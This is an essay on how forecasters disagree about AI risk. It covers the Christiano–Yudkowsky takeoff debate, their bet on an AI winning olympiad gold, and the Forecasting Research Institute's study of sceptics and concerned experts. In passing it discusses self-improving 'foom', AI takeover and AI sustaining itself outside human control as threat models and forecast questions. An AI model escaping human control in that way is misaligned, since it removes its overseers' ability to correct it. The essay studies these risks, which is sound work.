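The larger number didn't change Christiano's view of takeoff, because he expects big jumps in fields like Go, where few people had worked on programs and there was little money until a large laboratory arrived. He thinks such jumps become rare as a field gets crowded. He expects companies to have invested trillions in AI by the time it can transform the economy, so he doesn't think anyone will be able to make a jump in AI research like the one DeepMind made in Go.

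Yudkowsky thought a trend found afterwards missed the point. He didn't recall anyone in the field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that they were about to challenge the professionals. He asked if Christiano had said so at the time, and Christiano would have had to search his old comments to check. But Yudkowsky hadn't predicted it either. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and he hadn't disagreed with them. Neither man had forecast the result, so AlphaGo is very weak evidence for one model over the other.

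They might have done better with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which was new that summer. Yudkowsky said it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, and he expected further jumps. Christiano said it was far better than any earlier demonstration but still not useful. He forecast that its value would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Five doublings from $10 million would bring it to $320 million a year.

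Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's smooth curve. Christiano wanted a number that one of them would bet above and the other below, because he didn't think he would be more surprised than Yudkowsky by a product that failed to make money. Yudkowsky suggested that he could win if income looked jumpy, but then worried that if several companies competed, income might not reflect much of the value. Christiano worried that betting on income would be unfair to Yudkowsky, because slow adoption could hide sudden gains in ability. Both were trying to be fair, but the discussion didn't lead to a bet.

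### Where the phrase comes from

The familiar wording, "I don't know how to operate your view", comes from a comment thread about a neighbouring conversation between Yudkowsky and Ngo, where a commenter uses it to label the part in which Yudkowsky says this to Christiano. Yudkowsky seems never to have put it quite that way. He came closest on 22 September, after Christiano said that anyone who calls a style of reasoning garbage ought to be willing to bet against it. Yudkowsky replied that he had been trying to phrase the charge more gently. He said that when he tried to "operate this style of thought" himself, it fitted the past badly, and he couldn't see why it implied one thing and not another.

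Yudkowsky's favourite example was Steve Jobs. Gradualism led him to expect that, among billions of people, somebody would be 90% as good as Jobs at running Apple, but he had heard that Jobs searched for such a successor and failed. When Ngo asked for a source, it turned out that a friend had told him. Yudkowsky said he had made the same mistake about himself when he spent years writing essays in the hope of producing more people like him.

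Christiano thought none of this followed. He expects progress in a field to resemble past progress in that field, and he concludes nothing from this about how much individual people differ. Carl Shulman, who had also taken part in the 2008 debate, gave the economist's answer, which was to look at real data on how ability, income and market share vary. He said Jobs looks like an ordinary extreme case in such data. Yudkowsky suspected that gradualists were deciding where their rule applied after seeing the outcome.

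Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had a similar difficulty with Yudkowsky's model. He said that if he gave the sort of jump Yudkowsky described more than a 5% chance, he didn't know how to avoid giving the same chance to countless start-ups that promise to revolutionise their industries. On 2 October Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, compared the two complaints. He said Yudkowsky's side couldn't operate the gradual model without making bad predictions about Steve Jobs, while the other side couldn't operate the model with hidden breakthroughs without making bad predictions about start-ups. He wanted to know whether the disagreement would look different once both sides could operate both models.

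Twice in the transcripts, one of them derived an answer from the other's model and then learned whether it was right. In one case, Christiano suggested that a question close to the core of their disagreement was whether GPT-3 plus five person-years of engineering would foom. Yudkowsky couldn't tell which side each of them was supposed to take, and guessed that Christiano would say no. Christiano said yes. On his model, a system past a fairly low threshold would eventually foom, though GPT-3 would take much longer than humanity. Yudkowsky's mistake is understandable, since a week earlier Christiano had agreed that GPT-3 as it stood would never foom and would go on producing web pages.

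Christiano tried to predict Yudkowsky's forecast about the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Christiano himself gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before world growth held at 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance of a proof before several years of AI-driven growth at that rate above 90%. Yudkowsky did think such growth was very unlikely to come first, because he expected the world to end before it happened. But he put the chance of a machine proof before the world ended at only about 40% to 65%, depending on how long was left. Christiano was right that Yudkowsky would favor the proof coming before the growth, but he missed the reason, so he would have mispredicted Yudkowsky's answer about the proof alone.

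### Predictions in advance

Christiano admitted to Yudkowsky on the first night, "I think I don't understand your view that well", but he wouldn't accept that events supported that view. He demanded predictions in advance, and to get them he offered to bet on benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries, the economic value of language models, or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose.

Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know much about the period before the end. His confident claims were about what happens once AI has risen above the "turbulence" of the early stages. He also expected a bet to fall through. He would say that AI was taking less and less time to pass through the human range, somebody would collect the data, and Christiano would predict that the trend would continue. If asked about next year, both of them would extend the trend, as a superforecaster does.

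Yudkowsky preferred to bet on a collection of trends, because he expected some of them to break upward but didn't know which. In 2015, for example, he couldn't have picked Go as one that would. Christiano was willing if they could find a way to count the breaks. Cotra, who had built a forecasting model on trends in computing power, couldn't see why Yudkowsky wouldn't take such a bet on a handful of benchmarks. Yudkowsky said that people work to raise benchmark scores, so he trusted those trends more than most. He also didn't think it worth his time to learn to beat superforecasters just to prove a point.

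Christiano replied, reasonably, that if the two models make the same predictions about everything before the end, neither has a better record, and Yudkowsky should stop claiming one. He accepted that their crux might have no early consequences, as long as nobody claimed predictive credit for it. Yudkowsky's position is coherent, since a model can be right about a threshold without predicting anything about the years before it. But other people can't check such a model until it is too late for the check to be useful.

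Yudkowsky eventually proposed that they instead start from their two pictures of the end and work backwards, asking which earlier events would feel more like living in one world or the other. He said that if developers spent more than $50 billion on a single model, an observer should begin to suspect that Christiano was right, and that $10 trillion would be far stronger evidence, perhaps by a factor of twenty. Salaries of $20 million a year for fairly good ordinary programmers would also support Christiano's view. These signs could count only against Yudkowsky's own view, so he asked for some that would worry Christiano.

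Christiano's best answer was that he would be surprised if one clever idea helped more than quadrupling spending on computing power, and more surprised with every year that the field grew. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the network design from 2017 that language models use. Christiano doubted that it had helped that much. He then checked the original paper and found that the transformer had apparently matched older translation methods with about 100 times less computing power for one language pair and 10 times less for another. "So I guess lesson learned," he said. He granted that this counted against his view and wanted somebody to look into the figure, but for the time being he still predicted that gains of that size would die out. He said it would count significantly against him if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory at translation by a factor of ten within the next year.

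This was the most productive hour of the exchange. Yudkowsky for once had a statement of what Christiano's model ruled out, and he said he was growing optimistic. They had less success when they disagreed over whether AI would need large new ideas or mostly bigger networks. Christiano listed possible changes to a network's design, and Yudkowsky sorted them into large and small. Counting the large changes would not settle the disagreement because, as Christiano pointed out, researchers were already making changes that Yudkowsky would call large more than once a year, usually for modest gains.

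### Other people as interpreters

Cotra did the most to make each model usable to someone who didn't hold it. She noticed that both men told the story of the Wright brothers but used it differently. In Yudkowsky's version, the first flight stands for the arrival of human-level AI, and the earlier history of travel stands for everything before it. In Christiano's version, the first flight was something like AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and the present corresponds to the decades in which engineers turned a feeble prototype into an airline industry. Both can agree that the aeroplane flew suddenly and that air travel grew slowly, but they disagree about whether AI's equivalent of the first flight has already happened.

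Christiano approved several of Cotra's summaries, but she had more trouble summarising Yudkowsky's views. The three had been discussing for a while whether humans are smarter than chimps mainly because of bigger brains when Cotra remarked that Yudkowsky's arguments were all about what separated hominids from dinosaurs. He apologised, explaining that he had thought the question was why elephants and dinosaurs never became intelligent. When she summarised his view of evolution, he rejected the summary and dictated a longer one. She also said he expected a greater than two-thirds chance of doom by 2030, which Rob Bensinger, another of his colleagues, later corrected in a note.

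A research group called AI Impacts had searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, including in the length of bridges and the size of ships, and found few. Christiano took this as evidence about AI, but Bensinger himself couldn't see the connection. He said that it makes no sense to worry that most shops don't sell books if you are in a bookshop, and that general intelligence has already taken over the world once.

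Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, explained the reasoning without using Christiano's vocabulary. Suppose someone says that a stranger named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. You can safely put the chance below 10%, because most people don't have one. If you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, you should raise your estimate. Shah started from about a 5% chance of a sudden jump in AI and had seen no detail comparable to the haunted house. Bensinger thought the human brain was that detail, but Shah didn't see why a brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial network. They still disagreed, but each could now say which fact would change the other's mind.

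Ngo separated three things people might learn from historical cases: whether technologies resemble one another, how rare great insights are, and how people tend to misjudge new inventions. He found Bensinger persuasive on the first but thought Bensinger was neglecting the other two. Scott Alexander later retold the debate for general readers, in the same essay that made Hanson seem to expect a slower takeoff than he did.

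Cotra also came closest to saying how much the models differed. She doubted that Yudkowsky expected the technology itself to be much jumpier than Christiano did. Early AI systems, left alone, would never foom, so their time to foom is infinite, but at some point it becomes finite. She suggested that Yudkowsky thinks it will drop straight to something short, while Christiano thinks it will first be very long and then shrink. Christiano said that this was probably the main disagreement.

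Yudkowsky's reactor fits this description better than it fits a simple contest between smooth and sudden takeoff. If the multiplication factor *k* is above 1, activity doubles every ln 2 / ln *k* generations; otherwise it never doubles. The doubling time is about 693 generations at *k* = 1.001, 70 at 1.01 and 7 at 1.1. A continuous rise in *k* therefore carries the reactor across a sharp boundary at 1, as Yudkowsky says, but growth just past that boundary can be slow, as Christiano says.

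How slow this is depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes. If a round takes an hour, 693 rounds take a month, and hardly anyone would have time to react. If a round takes a month, 693 rounds take 58 years, during which ordinary research would push *k* much higher. The example can't show whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right without the length of a round and the speed at which *k* rises, and neither man supplied both numbers. If they had, part of their structural disagreement would have become a disagreement about parameters.

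Neither man announced a new forecast for takeoff, but they eventually gave different numbers for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of Christiano's many offers, made on 21 September, had been to predict how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of an olympiad medallist.

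## A bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for pre-university students. They sit two exams of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

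In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky were still looking for something to bet on, now in a public comment thread. They came close to a bet on romantic chatbots, though neither gave a probability. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's first impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars had "freedom-of-the-road". But he worried that a restricted self-driving service might earn $10 billion in some lightly regulated niche, and Christiano wasn't sure what freedom of the road meant.

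They did better with mathematics. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised at all if AI began proving hard theorems in 2023 and won olympiad gold in 2024. Someone replied that the chance of gold by 2025 was about 8% on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%.

### The terms

Christiano (2022) recorded the predictions that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8% that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 olympiads could win gold at it within the students' time limits. He first listed Yudkowsky's estimate as above 16%, then changed it to 16% after emailing him. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. His rule usually counted problem 6 as the hardest, but chose problem 3 in years with certain combinations of subjects. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest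 problem. The stake was what Christiano called epistemic credit, meaning how much weight other people should give each man's views.

Christiano also said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. A silver or bronze medal would change neither number. If an AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would raise both probabilities by less.

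### The medals of July 2025

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard with 28 points. Shortly before the 2025 contest, a play-money market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, showed a 45% chance of gold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind then announced, within days of each other, that their experimental language models had solved the first five problems. Each model scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Neither solved problem 6, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule. OpenAI arranged its own grading, by three former IMO medallists who had to agree. IT-Online reported that the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students' work.

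The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), cautioned that results of this kind are hard to compare. He pointed out that a team of students would do much better if it had several days per problem, or if its leader could submit only the best of six attempts or quietly withdraw after a bad day.

In a comment on the market page before the contest, Christiano said he would concede if a company credibly announced that a system built before 15 July had fully solved enough problems for gold within the time limits. The system could write many candidate proofs so long as it chose one itself, and he would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible. Google's result fits these terms, as does OpenAI's if the company described its test accurately. The market resolved to "yes", which Christiano confirmed. Mowshowitz thought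 the outcome "not super clear cut", because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did.

A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models had achieved perfect scores, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

### One bit

A likelihood ratio compares two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it. Its base-2 logarithm expresses the ratio in bits, and each bit doubles the odds.

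| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

An observer who had trusted both men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the observer would have favoured Christiano by only 52% to 48%. Christiano risked more, but he thought he was much more likely to win. He could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits, by his own probabilities. Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, by his.

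These are tiny amounts. Someone who thinks Christiano's account of takeoff is ten times as likely as Yudkowsky's needs 3.3 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Getting that much evidence would take more than 60 independent bets like this one, on average, even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were exactly right. Yudkowsky won because he gave gold a higher probability than Christiano did, but he also thought it was unlikely, so his win is a weaker achievement than predicting the medal.

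The bet's outcome provides less than one bit of evidence about whose model is right. Christiano first wrote that an observer who had given the two men equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much. A reader objected that a factor of about 1.05 would be more sensible, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Another commenter added that the bet tested only a few hours of each man's thinking, whereas people want to know which model is right. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark to a footnote.

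A made-up example shows how doubt about the figures weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that 8% and 16% accurately reflect the two models, and that otherwise both models give gold a 12% chance. The probability of gold is then 11.6% on Christiano's model and 12.4% on Yudkowsky's, so the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.07, close to the reader's figure.

Christiano's planned change of mind about takeoff was larger than that. Going from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds of a hard takeoff by 2.3. Combined with his 8% for gold, this implies that he thought gold about 13% likely if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6% likely if not, so gold would have been a surprise either way. He had also planned to make the full change only if he lost more clearly than he did, and he didn't say how much a less clear loss would change his estimate.

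### Where the numbers came from

Neither man is likely to have derived his probability from his model of takeoff. Yudkowsky got his by doubling Metaculus's figure, and he said he would have to look into the matter before confidently going higher.

Christiano started from his memories of competing in the 2008 olympiad. At first he thought gold was well over five years away, and he gave it 4%. He then went through the papers from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and within reach in two. He had forgotten how often four problems out of six are enough for gold, and he raised his estimate to 8%. He later said on the market page that the revision was "not really about AI forecasting", since he made it within a week without seeing any progress in AI. He thought he had overestimated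 the difficulty of tasks in his own field, as people often do.

Christiano's model of takeoff gave him no particular reason to go as low as 8%. He expects sudden jumps in fields where few people work, as with Go before DeepMind arrived, and he noted that investment in theorem proving had historically been low. Someone who used his model without knowing his hunch about mathematics might well have guessed higher. He said the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he thought it gave little evidence about whether trends continue or whether progress is smooth in fields where many people work.

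Under Yudkowsky's model, surprises could come almost anywhere, but the model can't be used to predict where. One reader of the thread wanted him to name a lower rank in the contest that he thought an AI would probably reach. Another reader replied that this was "Paul-omorphizing" Yudkowsky, or treating him as if he reasoned like Paul Christiano. This second reader thought Yudkowsky could give 16% to enormous progress in theorem proving without giving more than 50% to moderate progress, because he spreads his expectations widely. Yudkowsky had already said much the same, that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years to which he gave 75% and Christiano 25%. The second reader had used Yudkowsky's model to work out his answer, which Christiano had rarely managed to do in weeks of argument.

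People can also reach Yudkowsky's number without his model. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky on this question and go higher than 16%, which made him uneasy about the bet. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side but believed their reasons differed from his. The medal was evidence in favor of everyone who had expected fast progress in AI mathematics, including those who expect a slow takeoff. Most forecasters had not expected it. In figures that Mowshowitz reproduces, the median predicted date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later.

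How the AI systems won gold is also more informative than the fact that they won. Christiano had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would get lucky with an easy exam. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. Language models won the medals in an easy year and failed on the hard combinatorics problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems that easy. If one of the five had been harder, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would have gained his eighth of a bit.

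### The case for betting

A bet makes people specify what they are predicting. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano required a system built before the contest. Christiano said he would have gone to 10% on a version that let companies attempt the 2025 exam until the end of that year. He added that if Yudkowsky had claimed victory on such an attempt, the two hadn't been predicting the same event. Without a bet, they could have argued about AI and mathematics for years and not noticed the difference.

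Christiano also went back to the old IMO papers because he expected to be scored, and after reading them he doubled his estimate, before any AI had attempted the contest. This seems to me the most underrated benefit of the exercise, since he corrected a mistake nearly four years before he could have learned of it from the medals.

Because both forecasts were recorded beforehand, they limit what Christiano and Yudkowsky can claim in hindsight. OpenAI's Alexander Wei described the medal as the latest step in a series of mathematics tests that take top humans roughly 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes per problem. A gradualist could point to that series and say that gold arrived on schedule, but Christiano can't easily do so because he had published a forecast of 8%. He suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if an AI won, and urged him to state a higher probability beforehand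 if so. Yudkowsky stayed at 16%, so he can't now claim to have thought gold likely.

### The case against

Bets are least useful when two models make the same predictions until late. Participants in the 2025 workshop on near-term disagreements also ran into this difficulty. Christiano said that many other questions bore more directly on his dispute with Yudkowsky, but that they hadn't found a disagreement on any of them. They were left with a question that was easy to settle but only loosely connected to takeoff. Christiano also pointed out a selection effect, since Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he most disagreed with. Choosing predictions this way tends to turn up a forecaster's careless guesses, which may have little to do with his model. After the medals, one reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* admitted they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement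 were".

Yudkowsky commented under the post that he had earlier looked for bets closer to the centre of their disagreement. He had named several events he thought likelier if Christiano's model was right than if his own was: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on the economy doubling. But he didn't expect many programmers ever to earn $10 million, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after people had already faced the danger from AI. Yudkowsky had therefore derived two forecasts from Christiano's model that Christiano rejected.

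Another problem with the growth bet was that Yudkowsky would win only once the end of the world looked too close to leave time for four years of growth. Christiano found it unsatisfying that the bet wouldn't pay out "until right before the end". By then, neither money nor a reputation for good forecasting would be of much use to the winner. The usual remedy is for the optimist to pay first and collect a larger sum later if the world survives. If he pays $100 now to get $200 back, he breaks even at a 50% chance of survival, ignoring interest. This tests how likely each person thinks a catastrophe is, but it doesn't test whether growth would speed up first.

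Milestones are also hard to define before anyone knows how an AI will reach them. A former jury member of another mathematics competition warned Christiano that special-purpose programs could solve many olympiad problems that students find difficult, and thought such a program might score 35 points on the 2015 exam without coming close to the ability needed for the hardest problem. Christiano tried to allow for this with his separate 4% prediction, but other readers found problems that would count as hardest under his rule and still be easy for a machine.

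Yudkowsky also objected that the milestones he cared about were much harder to specify in advance than to recognise afterwards. One example was GPT-3 becoming useful for tasks that people described to it, with no retraining.

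## The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the danger from AI. It gathered far more people than had joined the earlier debates and recorded their forecasts before and after they argued.

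FRI began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In a later summary, FRI and Rose Hadshar count 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts), who deliberated in four stages on questions about human extinction and other catastrophes. An ordinary tournament, which rewards only accuracy, suits such questions badly because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. FRI therefore also gave participants a reason to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

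The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about every threat, including nuclear war and engineered disease, but the gap was widest for AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

Readers of these results doubted that the two sides had really engaged with each other. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments about extinction before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time among people worried about AI that he had mostly forgotten that smart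 people could think the recent advances were hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

FRI designed a second study partly to answer these critics. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to locate or settle their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

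The study ran through April and May 2023 with two groups of eleven people. FRI drew the sceptics from the tournament, choosing people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, FRI looked for people it expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The published results use aliases starting with A to K for the sceptics and P to Z for the concerned group.

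The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with a member of the other group. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls and stepped in when forum threads turned combative. The sceptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Most also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on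 the project and the median concerned participant 31, so the study tested sceptics' ability to absorb the case for concern much more thoroughly than it tested concerned participants' ability to absorb the case for scepticism.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
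| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' forecasts barely changed, and whether they rose or fell depends on which average is used. Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics had little to do with this. Three of the six said they were less worried because of the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had come out just before the study began, and politicians and the public had started to take notice. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

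The groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%.

### Could each side state the other's case?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The first was that the groups had not engaged properly or did not understand each other's arguments. To test this, the researchers asked all participants at the end to name the three best arguments for each side. They then compared the arguments each group gave for its own side with those the other group gave for that side.

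The lists match well. Both groups wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Both also wrote that AI was advancing fast, that past rates are a poor guide to something unprecedented, and that competition might make developers careless. Some sceptics described the complaint that the concerned group had about them. Blake, for example, wrote that the sceptical side was too attached to base rates, which are how often similar things happened in the past.

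However, the lists have some gaps. The sceptics argue that nobody has shown why an AI would want to harm large numbers of people. In the researchers' compilation, the concerned group's version of the sceptical case does not include this argument, although Rosenberg and colleagues identify AI's likely goals as one of the main sources of the dispute. The concerned group argues that *survival* would require many things to go right, but the sceptics' version of their case leaves this out. Some omissions are inevitable with only three arguments per person, but these are the assumptions a person would most need to operate the other group's model.

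The evidence is also weaker than an ideological Turing test would provide. The researchers judged the likeness themselves, and during the project they did not directly ask participants whether the other group had understood them. In the final survey, seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group's understanding of their views and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied with the sceptics' understanding and three were dissatisfied. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the misunderstanding explanation in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, particularly because they grant that understanding a view may go deeper than being able to summarise it.

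Deriving forecasts is one such level. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no exercise in which a participant guessed the other group's answers to new questions. Their design would have made this easy, because both groups answered the same 37 questions and a sceptic's guesses about the concerned group could have been scored within days.

### How to measure a crux

Testing the other explanations required better questions. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

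For each candidate crux, people gave the probability that it would happen and their probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then worked out the probability of catastrophe if it did not happen, since a coherent forecaster's two conditional estimates must average out to their present one:

P(catastrophe | no) = [P(catastrophe) − P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes)] / P(no)

The study's most useful question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could sustain themselves outside human control. Yael, a member of the concerned group, gave catastrophe a 22.9% chance and this finding a 31.5% chance. The finding would raise Yael's estimate of catastrophe to 30.5%. This implies that the estimate would fall to (22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) / 0.685 = 19.4% without it.

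*Value of information* measures how much knowing the answer to a question would change one person's belief, in expectation. A startling event counts for little if it is very unlikely, and so does a likely event that would change nothing. The published figures fit a standard formula from information theory. The size of a move from an old probability *q* to a new one *p* is

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

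and the value of information is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. With base-10 logarithms, Yael's rise to 30.5% has a size of 0.0066 and the fall to 19.4% a size of 0.0016. The average is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.0032. A crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe would occur would be worth 0.234 to Yael, so this question supplies about 1.35% of the maximum.

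The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The second change still has a raw score nearly nine times as high. But as a share of the maximum score, the first change is larger, at about 5% compared with 0.8%. Shares of the maximum are therefore better for comparing the two groups.

*Value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people's forecasts would be, in expectation, once they knew the answer. In the worked example, Yael's counterpart is Blake, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.20% and the probability of the evaluators' finding at 15%, and would hardly change the first estimate if the finding occurred.

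| | Yael | Blake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators report the finding | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

To weight the two outcomes, the researchers take the geometric mean of Yael's and Blake's odds for the finding. The odds are 0.460 and 0.176, so the mean is 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%. The researchers report an expected gap of 21.48 points, which is 1.22 points, or 5.35%, smaller than the current gap. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of only one point. The results differ because the study measures disagreement by how much each person would gain, in a logarithmic score, from adopting the other's probability if the other were right. Disagreement falls by 5.35% on that scale, and the researchers then reduced the gap in points by the same percentage.

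Even this small convergence depends on whose probability is correct. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as today. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, because anyone who expected that should already have lowered their estimate. The predicted convergence comes from combining Yael's probability with Blake's lower probability that evaluators will ever report such a thing.

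### What would change their minds

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Their forecasts did differ on many questions, but learning the answers would close little of the gap between them. The question about the evaluators' finding was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, and no other question was best for more than seven. Its answer would remove about 5% of the disagreement for the median pair.

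The table lists the most informative questions for each group. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Group | Event by 2030 | Group's median chance of it | Median risk estimate if it happens | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 2.43% |
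| Concerned | Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% |
| Concerned | Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 1.51% |
| Concerned | Evaluators find AI can sustain itself outside human control | 25% | 25% | 1.35% |
| Sceptics | The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 1.15% |
| Sceptics | Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
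| Sceptics | An AI deliberately swings a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 0.03% |

Each group would learn most from finding out that people who now agree with it had changed their minds. Four of the five named researchers, Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, had taken part in the 2021 debate on takeoff. This kind of crux shows whom the participants trust, but not what would persuade those people. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants treated a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared. Neither group would give much weight to a change of mind on the other side. The concerned would pay some attention if superforecasters grew worried, but the median sceptic would not update at all if alignment researchers became less worried. Gus, a sceptic, reasoned that if these researchers couldn't convince him now, he had no clear reason to follow them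 later.

This question would therefore move the groups' forecasts further apart. Riley, who was concerned, put the probability of catastrophe at 30% and would lower it to 15% if the researchers became less worried, or raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the most likely result is that Riley's forecast rises while Claire's stays the same.

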